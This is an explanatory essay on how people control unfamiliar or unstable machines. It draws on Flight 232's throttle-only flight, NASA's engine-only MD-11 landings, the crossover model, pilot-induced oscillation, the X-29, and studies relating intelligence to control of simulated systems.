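The crew was very experienced. The captain had almost 30,000 hours of flight time with United, 7,190 of them in the DC-10. The first officer had about 20,000 hours and the second officer about 15,000, though only 33 of the second officer's hours were in a DC-10. An off-duty instructor who checked other DC-10 pilots was travelling as a passenger and came forward to work the throttles, one in each hand, while the captain and first officer tried the flight controls. None of this experience included a total loss of hydraulics. The manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had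 thought it so unlikely that there was no procedure for it, and the closest training exercise left one of the three hydraulic systems working.

Steering with the engines was difficult for reasons similar to those in the water tank example. More thrust on one side swings the nose towards the other side, and the shape of the wings then makes the aircraft roll and turn. More thrust on both sides eventually makes it climb. But the tail surfaces that normally set its balance had stopped moving, so the DC-10 kept returning towards one particular speed. If it flew too slowly, it lost lift, descended, gained speed, overshot and climbed again. Each cycle of this swing, called a *phugoid*, took about a minute. The pilots could have damped it with small, well-timed changes in thrust, but they needed the same two levers to stop the aircraft rolling to the right. Manoeuvres using thrust could take 20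 to 40 seconds to have their effect, compared with several seconds for normal controls, so the pilots could not fully correct any error they noticed in the last 20 seconds before landing.

The crew flew like this for 44 minutes and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. Controllers had planned for a runway almost 9,000 feet long, but the aircraft was lined up with a closed one of 6,600 feet, and the captain decided not to risk more turns. About 100 feet above the ground, the nose dropped, followed by the right wing. The DC-10 hit the edge of the runway at about 215 knots. In its last 20 seconds it was descending at 27 feet a second. The landing gear of the MD-11, the DC-10's successor, is designed for at most 10 feet a second at its maximum landing weight.

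The aircraft rolled over, broke up and caught fire, and 184 of the 296 people survived. (The NTSB's official count has 111 deaths, because under its rules a passenger who died 31 days later counted as seriously injured.)

Afterwards, the NTSB asked qualified DC-10 pilots, including airline captains, instructors and test pilots, to fly the same emergency in a simulator that investigators had checked against the aircraft's flight recorder. The pilots could control speed, direction, attitude, touchdown point or rate of descent separately, but hardly ever all at once. The NTSB called landing at a chosen point and speed "a highly random event" and concluded that airline crews could not learn to do it safely. It praised the crew of Flight 232 for doing far better than anyone could reasonably expect.

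This is mixed evidence about human control. The aircraft now behaved quite differently, yet in less than an hour, without instructions, the crew learned enough to fly it to an airport. They still couldn't land it safely, and the simulator results suggest that a lack of practice was not the main reason.

### A computer with the same two engines

NASA's work suggests that a DC-10 without hydraulics was not simply uncontrollable. Its researchers began studying the problem in 1989, after about ten military and civilian incidents over 20 years in which lost flight controls led to some 1,200 deaths (NASA, 2001). *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System* (Burcham, Burken and colleagues, 1997) gives the fullest account of their tests on a large airliner.

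Researchers first had pilots steer with the throttles by hand, in simulators and real aircraft of many types. In every type, pilots could keep the flight path and direction within a few degrees of what they wanted, but a safe landing was extremely difficult. Pilots improved quickly with practice in the MD-11 simulator, and in September 1992 a crew flew a real MD-11 this way for almost four hours. Of their four low approaches to a runway, only the third might have led to an acceptable landing. Simulators could also make the task seem easier than it was. According to *Flight testing and simulation of an F-15 airplane using throttles*, pilots could land that fighter by throttle with practice in an early simulator, but manual approaches in the aircraft were much harder.

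The researchers then let a computer set the thrust. The pilot used the ordinary autopilot knobs to choose a direction and an angle of descent. The computer compared these with what the aircraft was doing and sent a thrust command to each engine, including corrections to damp the swings. An early study by McDonnell Douglas predicted that this would increase the damping ratio of the phugoid from 0.02 to 0.55. By the standard formula for a damped oscillation, each swing would be about 88% as large as the one before at the lower ratio, and less than 2% as large at the higher one.

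On 29 August 1995 the test pilot Gordon Fullerton landed an MD-11 this way, which NASA describes as the first landing of a transport aircraft under engine power alone. The safety pilot helped by moving the elevator slightly just before touchdown. The second landing needed no such help, and the aircraft touched down on the centreline, descending at 4 feet a second. In later tests the computer also followed the airport's radio landing beam, and all 16 pilots in a series of demonstrations approached successfully at the first attempt. Without the beam, a new pilot needed three or four attempts in turbulence.

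Burcham and colleagues also tried the system on two pilots who had never seen it in operation. In a simulator, the researchers failed all the hydraulics soon after take-off and showed the crew a short notice on how to switch on the system. The pilots flew back to Los Angeles and followed the beam down to 20 feet, but the aircraft floated along most of the runway and they went around. Although they did not land on that approach, they did much better than most experts had managed by hand.

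The computer used the same engines as the pilots, so the difficulty of landing the MD-11 by hand came largely from the limits of human control. Human engineers were still able to design a controller that overcame those limits, though it took years of work and many simulator trials.

It is less certain that the system would have saved Flight 232. Burcham and colleagues tested an intact MD-11 and turned its hydraulics off completely only at altitude. The damaged DC-10 needed about twice as much thrust on the right as on the left to keep its wings level. An automatic system would have had to cope with this, and perhaps with other damage that nobody had simulated.

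Pilots can land some aircraft by hand using only the throttles. In November 2003, a missile hit a DHL Airbus A300 cargo plane as it left Baghdad, and the plane lost all its hydraulics. The crew of three steered back to the airport with the throttles and landed. The aircraft ran off the runway, but they all survived. The attack renewed interest in NASA's system. In Aviation Today's *Safety Throttles Only Aircraft Control* (2004), David Hayes of the Air Line Pilots Association argued that airlines could install it for less than the price of a tank of fuel, since it needed only "a few hundred lines of computer code".

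## How does a person adapt to an unfamiliar machine, and where does this fail?

The crew of Flight 232 had to fly differently because their aircraft had changed. Engineers began to study this kind of adjustment in the Second World War, when gunners had to track fast aircraft with power-driven guns. A gunner turned a handle and a motor swung the gun, so accuracy depended on how well the gunner and the motor worked together. This research led to *manual control theory*, in which engineers treat the person as a component of the feedback loop and try to predict how that person will control a given machine.

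Before the Second World War, two British aeronautical researchers thought it nearly hopeless to analyse how a pilot controls an aircraft. They argued that pilots change their method to suit each aircraft, perhaps without noticing, so there are too many possible laws of behaviour. The electrical engineer Arnold Tustin later attempted such an analysis for gunners. He looked for a simple proportional relation between a gunner's error and the movement of the handle, so that he could apply the theory of automatic systems to the gunner. He described the gunner's behaviour as a regular response to the error plus a leftover, which he called the *remnant*.

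In papers published after his death in 1945, the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik described the operator as making separate corrections, about two a second, each completed before the next begins. This is called *intermittent control*. Tustin's smooth description has proved better for much skilled tracking, but Craik's fits some of the machines that are harder to control.

### What the machine leaves to the person

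A control stick can set a machine's position, speed or acceleration. If it sets position, the machine moves a fixed distance for each degree the stick moves, and stops when the stick stops. A car's steering wheel works more like a speed control, because it roughly sets how fast the car's heading changes. A stick that fires a spacecraft's thrusters sets acceleration, so the spacecraft keeps turning after the pilot centres the stick, until an opposite push stops it.

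In one series of recordings, a professional instructor pilot held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger and watched a screen that showed only the current error. The target wandered unpredictably, and the pilot tried to keep the error at zero. The pilot behaved quite differently with different machines. (The recording for position control comes from another person, with much less training.)

| Stick sets the machine's | What the person did | Person's delay |
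|---|---|---|
| position | kept moving the stick for as long as an error remained | 0.18 s |
| speed | held the stick over in proportion to the error | 0.14 s |
| acceleration | responded to how fast the error was changing | 0.43 s |

Speed control is easiest for the pilot, who only has to push the stick in proportion to the error. With position control, doing this would leave a permanent error, because the machine stops as soon as the stick does. The pilot therefore has to integrate the error, or add it up over time.

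Acceleration control is harder because a stick position that suits the current error will have built up too much speed by the time the error is gone. Suppose a spacecraft has to turn 10 degrees and its thrusters change the rate of turn by 1 degree per second every second. The quickest method is to thrust one way for 3.16 seconds, which covers 5 degrees, and then the other way for just as long. A pilot who reverses 0.3 seconds late covers 6 degrees before braking and needs another 6 to stop, overshooting by 2 degrees. To avoid this, the pilot has to respond to how fast the error is changing as well as its size, and judging speed by eye takes time, which is presumably why the delay was three times as long.

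The delays are rough estimates, because the researchers found them by sliding one recorded trace over another until the two matched. The changes in behaviour are much clearer.

### The crossover model

The combination of person and machine behaves more simply than the person does. In all three cases, the output moves towards the target at a speed proportional to the error a moment ago:

speed of output now = ω × error τ seconds ago

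Here τ is the delay, and ω (usually written with a subscript c) measures how hard the person corrects. If ω is 4 per second, an error of 1 centimetre makes the output move at 4 centimetres a second. This is the *crossover model* of the engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues. *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (Ivancevic and Jovanovic, 2009) gives it as K × e^(−τs) ÷ s, where K is the strength of correction, the exponential is the delay and division by s is integration. The person supplies whatever the machine lacks for the two together to act like an integrator with a delay.

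The tank operator in the first example followed the same rule when she set the valve to close the whole gap in one minute.

In *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems*, McRuer, Graham and colleagues (1965) varied both the machine and the signal that pilots had to follow, and wrote of the pilot's "enormously adaptive nature". Their model is good evidence that people have a general ability to control machines, because one rule covers machines that need opposite kinds of behaviour from the pilot. But the model describes people after extensive practice, so it doesn't show that anyone can run an unfamiliar machine immediately. It also describes only successful control, which people achieve by adding up the error over time or by responding to how fast it changes. The rule doesn't imply that they could supply any other response a machine might need.

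The model also makes it possible to calculate when a loop will become unstable. Imagine that the error swings back and forth in a regular wave. The person's corrections come late, and if they come late by half a cycle, they push the machine away from the target just when they should push it back. Half a cycle is 180 degrees. The integrator always accounts for 90 of these, and the delay takes up more of them the faster the wave. What matters is the wave at which a correction is exactly as large as the error that caused it, and its frequency is ω. The number of degrees left over at this frequency is the *phase margin*:

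phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × ω × τ

The 57.3 converts radians into degrees. At a crossover frequency of 4 radians a second, one swing takes about 1.6 seconds. A delay of 0.2 seconds then uses up 46 degrees and leaves a margin of 44 degrees, which engineers would usually accept. A delay of 0.4 seconds uses up 92 degrees, so the margin is about −2 degrees and each swing is slightly larger than the last.

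A person can restore the margin by correcting less forcefully, but the machine then follows its target less closely. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, lowering the crossover frequency ω to 2 radians a second brings the margin back to 44 degrees. By a rule of thumb from the model, the typical error, as a share of the target's own movement, is 0.58 times the highest frequency in that movement divided by ω. For a target that moves at up to 1 radian a second, halving ω from 4 to 2 raises the error from about 14% to about 29%. The instructor pilot would have faced a similar choice. For a margin of 44 degrees, a delay of 0.14 seconds allows a crossover frequency of 5.7 radians a second, but the 0.43 seconds the pilot needed with acceleration control allows only 1.9.

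Delay matters much less in slow systems, such as the simulated factories that psychologists use to study problem-solving. In fast machines, delay has the same effect whether it comes from a nerve, a hydraulic valve or an AI model's response time.

### Machines that change without warning

A pilot who has adapted well to one machine can control another badly. Many aircraft and spacecraft have a damper, a device that resists rotation, so the stick in effect sets the speed of rotation. If the damper fails, the stick sets the acceleration instead. Suppose a pilot responds to each degree of error, after a delay of 0.2 seconds, by commanding a correction of 4 degrees a second. After the failure, the same stick movement adds 4 degrees a second every second. If the pilot doesn't change method, the equations predict a swing every 3.3 seconds, each more than three times the size of the one before.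 An error of half a degree would pass 15 degrees in about ten seconds.

Researchers have tested people on such changes by altering the machine partway through a tracking run. They modelled the response in three phases. At first, the operator keeps controlling the new machine as if it were the old one. The operator then makes large, abrupt movements that remove the accumulated error almost as quickly as possible. Finally, the operator settles into the smooth response that suits the new machine.

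People can therefore adapt to a changed machine without stopping to retrain. But they recover only if they survive the first phase, when their skill with the old machine does harm. The third phase also requires a method they can carry out, and the crew of Flight 232 probably had no such method for landing safely.

### Third-order machines and intermittent control

The stick sets the output's position when there are no integrations between them, its speed when there is one, and its acceleration when there are two. A *third-order* machine has three, so the stick sets how fast the acceleration changes. To make such a machine act like a single integrator, the person would have to respond to the acceleration of the error, which is very hard to see on a screen. Trying to judge it would also add to the delay.

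Pilots guide a third-order machine whenever they line up with a runway. In a conventional aircraft, the stick roughly sets how fast the wings roll. Rolling changes the bank angle, the bank changes the heading, and the heading changes the sideways position. A pilot who could see only the distance from the centreline would find lining up nearly impossible. But pilots can also see the bank and the heading, so they split the task into steps. They choose a heading that will close the gap, a bank that will bring them to that heading, and a stick movement that will produce that bank. Each step is no harder than speed control.

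Success with a third-order machine may therefore depend more on the instruments than on the person. Engineers applied this idea in the 1950s when they developed "quickened" displays, which add the speed and acceleration of the error to the error itself. The operator then only has to keep one marker at zero, without having to estimate the speed and acceleration.

Without such help, people often give up smooth control. Ivancevic and Jovanovic describe an experiment on controlling high-order plants that compared an ordinary stick, which gives a larger command the further it moves, with a relay stick, which switches sharply between fixed commands. The relay stick improved performance by up to 50%. The experimenters suggested that sharp pulses make the machine's response easier to predict because the operator has less adding up to do. A pulse of known length produces a known change, and the operator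 can see its effect before giving the next. This pattern is closer to Craik's picture of the operator than to Tustin's.

Ivancevic and Jovanovic also report that people who work in this way often use less than the full command available. One explanation is that they allow for their own reaction time. If the spacecraft pilot stops accelerating once the spacecraft is turning at 1 degree a second, a reversal that comes 0.3 seconds late causes 0.3 degrees of overshoot instead of 2, but the turn takes 11 seconds rather than about 6.

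Waiting also helps people cope with very long delays. In one experiment, 36 people tracked a target that jumped from place to place, with delays of up to ten seconds before the picture showed their movements. They did worse with longer delays, and how much worse depended on how complicated the target's path was. Operators of remote-controlled arms and vehicles commonly make a small movement, wait to see the result and then make another. They can control a machine this way with almost any delay, as long as the machine stays where they left it.

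### Pilot-induced oscillation

In *pilot-induced oscillation*, a pilot's own corrections keep an aircraft swinging. This can happen even in an aircraft that would fly steadily if the pilot let go. The crossover model explains how it usually happens. The pilot corrects harder because the task has become urgent, often just above the runway, and this reduces the phase margin. The aircraft starts to swing, which seems to the pilot like a reason to correct even harder.

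On 26 October 1977, Fred Haise was trying to land the Space Shuttle *Enterprise*, a test vehicle without engines, at a chosen point on a concrete runway in California. The orbiter began to pitch up and down, bounced and rolled from side to side, and steadied only when Haise relaxed his grip on the stick. His co-pilot was Gordon Fullerton, who would later land the MD-11 using only its engines for control. Both were highly trained test pilots, and the orbiter was not faulty in the ordinary sense, but its control system took a noticeable fraction of a second to respond to the stick's movements.

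NASA then reproduced the problem by adding delays to the control system of an F-8 fighter. With about a tenth of a second of extra delay, one pilot ran into violent oscillations while landing. In a separate NASA simulation where pilots chased another aircraft, an extra delay of 0.047 seconds made some designs harder to fly. Pilots could tolerate at most about 0.14 seconds without flying worse or changing their method.

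The delay can also grow during the oscillation. A control surface, such as an elevator, can move only so fast, and it falls behind if the pilot moves the stick faster. The delay is therefore longest when the pilot is correcting most forcefully. In August 1993, a Saab Gripen fighter went out of control at an air display over Stockholm after rapid stick movements had driven its control surfaces to their maximum speed. The pilot ejected, and nobody was killed.

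These pilots knew how an aircraft works and had practised for thousands of hours. Knowing about pilot-induced oscillation helps somewhat, because the remedy is to correct less or let go, which is the opposite of what the situation seems to demand. But letting go does not work in an unstable aircraft. Engineers have mostly dealt with the problem by changing the aircraft, reducing delays and softening the response to sudden stick movements.

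### How unstable a machine can a person control?

For the simplest unstable machine, it is possible to derive an exact limit. Call the error x and suppose that it grows at a rate λ, so that with λ = 2 per second an error of 1 centimetre grows at 2 centimetres a second. The person pushes back in proportion to the error, with strength k, but only after a delay of τ:

speed of error now = λ × x now − k × x τ seconds ago

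The correction has to be stronger than the growth, so k must exceed λ. It must also be weak enough not to cause growing swings. On the border between swings that die away and swings that grow, the error follows a regular wave of some frequency ω. If one puts such a wave into the equation, the equation holds only if

k × cos(ωτ) = λ and k × sin(ωτ) = ω

Dividing the second condition by the first gives tan(ωτ) = ω ÷ λ, and dividing both sides by ωτ gives

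tan(ωτ) ÷ ωτ = 1 ÷ (λτ)

The tangent of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees is larger than the angle in radians, so the left side is greater than 1. The equation has a solution in this range only if λτ, the growth rate times the delay, is less than 1. Then the upper limit on k is λ ÷ cos(ωτ), which is above the lower limit of λ, and any strength between the two will stabilise the machine. If λτ is 1 or more, any push strong enough to stop the growth is too strong for the delay.

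Well before that point, the person has to judge the strength of the correction very accurately:

| Growth rate × delay | Weakest correction that works | Strongest correction that works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | λ | 7.2 λ |
| 0.5 | λ | 2.5 λ |
| 0.7 | λ | 1.7 λ |
| 0.9 | λ | 1.17 λ |
| 0.99 | λ | 1.015 λ |

A person can be wrong by a factor of two and still keep control at 0.5, but at 0.9 they lose control with an error of 20% in the wrong direction.

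Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966), in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, built a test on this limit. The operator uses a stick to keep a marker centred while the machine gradually becomes more unstable, until the operator loses control. They designed the test so that the growth rate of an error at that moment would depend on little except the operator's delay, and found that this was mostly so. In theory, the limit is 5 per second for a delay of 0.2 seconds and about 7 per second for 0.14 seconds. This agrees fairly well with measurements of trained people, who typically lose control between 4 and 7 per second, when an error doubles in 0.10 to 0.17 seconds.

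The instructor pilot also tried an unstable machine with a growth rate of 2 per second and responded after 0.07 seconds, half the delay with the ordinary speed control. If that were the pilot's true minimum delay, the pilot could in theory control a growth rate of up to 14 per second, far beyond what people manage. Either the delay estimate is too low, or people lose control before reaching the theoretical limit because their movements are too irregular for such a narrow range of corrections, and probably both are true.

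The person understands the task, which is to keep one marker in the middle of a screen, but makes the right correction slightly too late, so this failure has little to do with reasoning. Practice and concentration can shorten the delay, but only by fractions of a second. Nothing in the derivation is specific to people, so it also applies to any other controller that responds in proportion to a delayed error.

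### The X-29

The X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings, first flew in 1984. Its designers accepted an unstable airframe because this reduced drag. Engineers measure this instability by the *static margin*, the distance between an aircraft's centre of gravity and the point where changes in lift act, as a percentage of the wing's front-to-back width. A negative margin means that the lift acts in front of the centre of gravity, so any rise of the nose makes it rise further. According to *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986), two earlier unstable research aircraft had margins of −5% and −8%. The X-29's was nearly −40%, and in the worst flight conditions an error doubled in 0.14 seconds.

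That is a growth rate of 4.95 per second. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the growth rate times the delay is 0.99, and the pilot would have to get the strength of every correction right to within about 1.5%. With the instructor pilot's 0.14-second delay in speed control, the product is 0.69. So the simple limit doesn't quite rule out a human pilot, and the best performers at the critical tracking task can cope with such a rate briefly.

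A real aircraft, however, is harder to control than the simple machine. Its control surfaces take time to move, which adds to the delay, and another 0.06 seconds would raise 0.69 back to 0.99. Gera also mentions slack in the mechanism that moves the surfaces, within which small corrections had no effect. In the tracking task, people reach these growth rates only at the point of losing control, and they have nothing else to attend to. A pilot also has to navigate, use the radio and land. Christian Gelzer, a NASA historian, told CNN that the aircraft was "unflyable – literally" without its digital flight computer. Engineers had concluded that if all three of its computers failed together, the aircraft would break up before the pilot could eject.

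According to NASA, the computers adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second. An error could grow by only about 13% between commands. In the 0.2 seconds a person might need to respond, it would have grown to 2.7 times its size. Stein (2003), a control engineer, observed that most dangerous uses of automatic control involve unstable systems like this one, which diverge too violently for a person to control.

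Gera reports that the X-29 was steady about every axis in its early test flights and that pilots found it easy to handle near the runway. By one measure, it took more than 0.2 seconds to respond to the stick. That delay alone would have made direct control of the bare airframe impossible, but no pilot complained of it, even in close formation. The computer stabilised the airframe, and the stick set how fast the nose rose or fell. The engineers had thus given the pilot speed control, which requires the least of a person.

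## Do people with higher general mental ability control unfamiliar systems better?

In systems much slower than the X-29, a person's reaction time hardly matters, and the main difficulty is finding out how the system works. Since the 1970s, psychologists have simulated such systems on computers and compared people's intelligence test scores with how well they control the simulations. These studies are the closest thing to a direct test in people of the claim that general intelligence entails general-purpose control.

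People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, *general mental ability* or *g*. According to Serpico and Frixione's *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?* (2018), *g* accounts for about 40% of the variance in test scores. Researchers disagree about whether any single mechanism in the brain produces it.

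People with higher general mental ability control unfamiliar systems better on average. But the relationship is moderate, and people with high ability often control simple systems badly.

### The sugar factory

One of the simplest of these systems comes from Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. A person runs an imaginary sugar factory and tries to produce 9,000 tons a round. The only decision is how many workers to employ, from 100 to 1,200 in steps of 100. The person sees each round's output but not the equation behind it:

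output now = 2 × workers − output last round + random term

Output is measured in thousands of tons and workers are counted in hundreds. The random term is −1, 0 or +1, and the computer keeps output between 1 and 12.

Suppose the factory has 600 workers and makes 6,000 tons. Without the random term, output would stay there, since 2 × 6 − 6 = 6. The seemingly sensible step of hiring 300 more workers to get the missing 3,000 tons raises output to 12,000 tons, since 2 × 9 − 6 = 12. That is 3,000 tons above the target. Dismissing those 300 workers then cuts output to the minimum of 1,000 tons. The table continues this example and compares it with two other rules, ignoring the random term.

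| Output in thousands of tons, by round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove 100 workers for every 1,000 tons of error | 6 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Hire 900 workers and wait | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Go halfway between the target and the last output | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The first rule overshoots because 100 extra workers add 2,000 tons, not 1,000. Under the second rule, 900 workers keep output at 9,000 tons only if it is already there. Otherwise, because the equation subtracts the previous round's output, a surplus in one round becomes an equal shortfall in the next, and output keeps alternating above and below 9,000 tons.

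The third rule comes from setting the output in the equation to 9, so that workers = (9 + last output) ÷ 2. After an output of 6 this is 7.5, and the nearest choices, 700 or 800 workers, give 8,000 or 10,000 tons before the random term is added. Experimenters usually count both as hits. With the random term, following the rule always produces a hit after an odd output, because the expected output is then exactly 9, and produces one two times in three after an even output. Odd and even outputs are equally common in the long run, so someone who knew the rule would hit the target in about 25 rounds out of 30.

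People do much worse than this. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) reports a replication with 38 students at the University of Bonn, who averaged about 8 hits in the first 30 rounds and 9 in the next 30. The best student managed 19. The students had got into university, and the system has one input, one output and no time pressure.

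The comparison is a little unfair to the students. They didn't know that 8,000 and 10,000 tons counted as hits, so some of them probably abandoned good settings. They also had only 60 rounds of practice, which is not much. In *Outcome Evaluation and Procedural Knowledge in Implicit Learning*, Fum and Stocco (2003) predicted that people would score better if told about the wider target, and the experiment supported this.

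Explaining how a system works does not always help people control it. Berry and Broadbent found that practice improved people's control of the factory but not their answers to questions about it, while verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Instruction did improve control when people also had to talk through what they were doing.

Berry and Broadbent's participants may have learned which responses work in which situations without learning any general rule. Dienes and Fahey describe this as a look-up table in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*. A person who learned only a table for this factory would have to start again with another machine, or even with another target.

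Fum and Stocco's results suggest that people learn something more general. With a target of 3,000 tons, newcomers averaged 10.6 hits in their first block of rounds. People who had first practised with a target of 9,000 tons averaged 12.8, almost as many as the 13.2 of people who had practised at 3,000 all along. Fum and Stocco think people gradually learn which simple tactics work. In their simulation with the usual 9,000-ton target, keeping the workforce the same succeeded about 11% of the time. Moving it halfway to its upper limit when output was low, or halfway to its lower limit when output was high, succeeded about 1% of the time. The second tactic is a crude version of the right way to operate a water tank, so experience with tanks might make a person worse at running the factory.

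None of this measures g, but Guido Gebauer and Nicholas Mackintosh did in 2007, when they gave several hundred German pupils intelligence tests, a control task of this kind and other learning tasks. Scores were related to intelligence when the pupils had been told to look for the underlying rule, but hardly at all otherwise. The benefit of g may therefore depend on whether a person tries to figure out how the machine works.

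### Hot water and beer

Delays cause trouble in slow systems too. In an experiment Crossman and Cooke described in 1962, people controlled the temperature of a water bath by adjusting the heater by hand. The thermometer responded slowly, so beginners who kept heating until the reading was right overshot the target, and the temperature then swung above and below it. With practice, they chose a setting in advance, waited and made a few small corrections, which was closer to open-loop control. They had to learn how long this particular bath took to respond, even though the physics of heating water is familiar to almost everyone.

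John Sterman's beer distribution game, published in 1989, spreads a similar delay over four people. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order beer from the next in line, and an order takes about four weeks to arrive even if the supplier has stock. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Customers buy 4 cases a week at first, then 8 from the fifth week. Players see only the orders that reach them and cannot talk to each other.

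Sterman analysed the records of 11 teams, made up of 44 Massachusetts Institute of Technology students and business executives. The teams' average cost was about $2,000, ten times what it would have been under a simple ordering rule. Stocks ran out, players ordered more and more, and the beer then arrived all at once. On average, players took account of only about a third of the beer they had already ordered, the same mistake the tank operator made with water. Most blamed the customers, wrongly believing that customer orders had gone up and down.

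Most of these players presumably had well above average g, which didn't prevent the error but may still have helped. In later experiments by Arunachalam Narayanan and Brent Moritz (2015), players who scored higher on a short test of reflective reasoning kept their costs lower.

### Why early studies found almost no correlation

Other psychologists wanted simulations that were more like real life. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues had 48 people govern a simulated town called Lohhausen for ten imaginary years. The program had more than 2,000 connected variables, according to Buchner's *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving* (1995). Over eight two-hour sessions, participants could change things such as taxes, housing and working conditions, but they had to get information and give orders through an experimenter. Their only instruction was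 to make sure the town prospered.

Some participants governed the town well and others ruined it, but their results had little to do with their intelligence test scores. Other early studies also found no correlation between how well people controlled such systems and their scores on standard tests such as Raven's matrices, in which people complete patterns of shapes. Some researchers concluded that intelligence tests don't measure the ability to handle complex real situations, and proposed a separate ability called *operative intelligence*.

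Lohhausen is weak evidence for this conclusion. Someone who believes a prosperous town needs low taxes may govern well by that standard but score badly by the experimenters'. Each person also governed only one town, which is like measuring mathematical ability with a single question. Self-confidence seemed to predict success, but the researchers measured it after the simulation. The psychologist Joachim Funke later found that a questionnaire on people's sense of control correlated much less with success when they answered it beforehand. Answers given afterwards probably reflected how well people had just done.

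How much information people have about the system also matters. Hörmann and Thomas had participants run the *Tailorshop*, a simulated shirt company with 24 variables, for 12 simulated months. Profits correlated with intelligence only when participants could see how the variables affected each other. But hiding information doesn't always remove the correlation. Hussy had people land a simulated spacecraft on the Moon, either with full information or with some gauges out of order. In both versions, the best predictor of success was what he called processing capacity, roughly reasoning ability.

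Prior beliefs can interfere as well. Beckmann presented the same set of equations either as an abstract machine with dials and gauges or as a cherry tree that needed water, light and warmth. People learned how the machine worked, and those who scored higher on tests of learning potential learned more. They learned nothing from the cherry tree version and kept their mistaken ideas about trees. So how hard a system is for a person to learn depends on more than its dynamics.

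### The size of the correlation

Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015), in *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and success with such systems. Intelligence therefore explains about 19% of the variance in success (the square of the correlation), leaving about 81% unexplained.

If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.43 also means that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people will control the system better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if intelligence and control were unrelated.

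The average combines quite different tasks. Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, separate the figures for very small artificial systems from those for realistic simulations:

| Type of system | Correlation with g | Variance explained | More intelligent of two people does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small artificial systems | 0.58 | 34% | 70% of the time |
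| All systems | 0.43 | 19% | 64% of the time |
| Realistic simulations | 0.34 | 12% | 61% of the time |

The correlation is therefore weakest for the simulations that most resemble the machines people operate. How much this matters depends on why the correlation differs between the two types.

MicroDYN is a common test that uses small systems, most with three inputs and three outputs (Schoppek and Fischer, 2015, *Complex problem solving*). People explore each system, draw a diagram of which input affects which output, and then try to reach target values, all in about five minutes. This is more like an intelligence test than like running a boiler, so a high correlation with intelligence test scores is unsurprising. Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017), in *When Less Is Less*, accept that such tests are useful for studying particular aspects of problem-solving but doubt that they measure the ability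 to solve complex problems.

The evidence may also be circular. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* (2022) mentions that researchers often dismiss complex simulations as measures of intelligence, partly because scores on them do not correlate well enough with static tests. If researchers keep only the tasks that correlate with intelligence tests, the average correlation will rise even though people's control of machines depends no more on general mental ability than before.

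### Unreliable scores and narrow samples

There are two statistical reasons to think that the correlations for realistic simulations are too low. One is that a single run is an unreliable measure of skill, since someone may do well by luck. An unreliable score cannot correlate strongly with anything:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

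Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 and the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9, where 1 means no random error. If a set of small systems also has a reliability of 0.9, researchers will observe a correlation of 0.54. If one run of a simulated company has a reliability of only 0.4, they will observe 0.36. The reliabilities are invented, but the results are close to the actual figures of 0.58 and 0.34. Differences in reliability could therefore explain most of the gap, although Süß and Kretzschmar think the tasks also make different demands.

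The other reason is *range restriction*. Many of the participants were students, who differ less in intelligence than the general population does, and this makes the effect of intelligence harder to detect. If students' scores are only two-thirds as spread out, the usual correction raises a correlation of 0.34 among students to about 0.48 in the general population.

The clearest example comes from the US Army Air Forces, which sent about 1,000 men to pilot training during the Second World War regardless of their scores on its selection tests. The psychologist Robert Thorndike reported the results in 1949. In the whole group, the combined test score correlated 0.64 with success in training. Among the 13% who would have met the standard the service later used, the correlation was only 0.18. Someone who studied only the qualified men might have concluded that the tests were nearly useless.

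These corrections make it more plausible that g matters a good deal. But a correlation only compares people with each other, so it would be just as high if everyone controlled the system badly. In the sugar factory, even the best Bonn student scored well below the 25 hits the equation allows.

### Reasoning and knowledge

Süß and Kretzschmar studied which mental abilities matter. In one study, 137 students from Berlin high schools ran the Tailorshop twice. In another, 152 students managed a simulated forest in an artificial world, designed so that knowledge of real forestry would help little. The intelligence test measured reasoning, creativity, memory for lists and speed at simple tasks. Only reasoning, especially with numbers, was a relevant predictor of performance. Working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, did not improve the prediction once they accounted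 for reasoning.

This makes sense for a slow system, because the person has to reason from changing figures to a pattern and then predict the effects of an action. Süß and Kretzschmar expect speed to matter more in simulations that run in real time. Their results therefore support a link between g and control only for systems that change little or not at all until the operator acts.

In the Tailorshop, reasoning and prior knowledge affected performance mainly indirectly, presumably by helping students learn how this particular company worked. Intelligence and knowledge are therefore complementary, because intelligence helps people acquire the knowledge on which much of their performance depends. Some realistic simulations are too complex to solve without prior knowledge.

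What people learn also depends on how they practise. Süß and Kretzschmar describe an experiment in which some participants explored a system freely while others worked towards a specific goal. The groups did equally well when tested on that goal, but the free explorers did better on a new one. They had apparently learned how the system worked, while the others had mostly learned how to reach their goal. Practising with several goals may not replace exploring. In a second sugar factory experiment with 81 students, Buchner and colleagues gave some students a new target in each block of 20 rounds. In the last block, these students averaged 6.3 hits, compared with 7.8 for students who had kept the same target.

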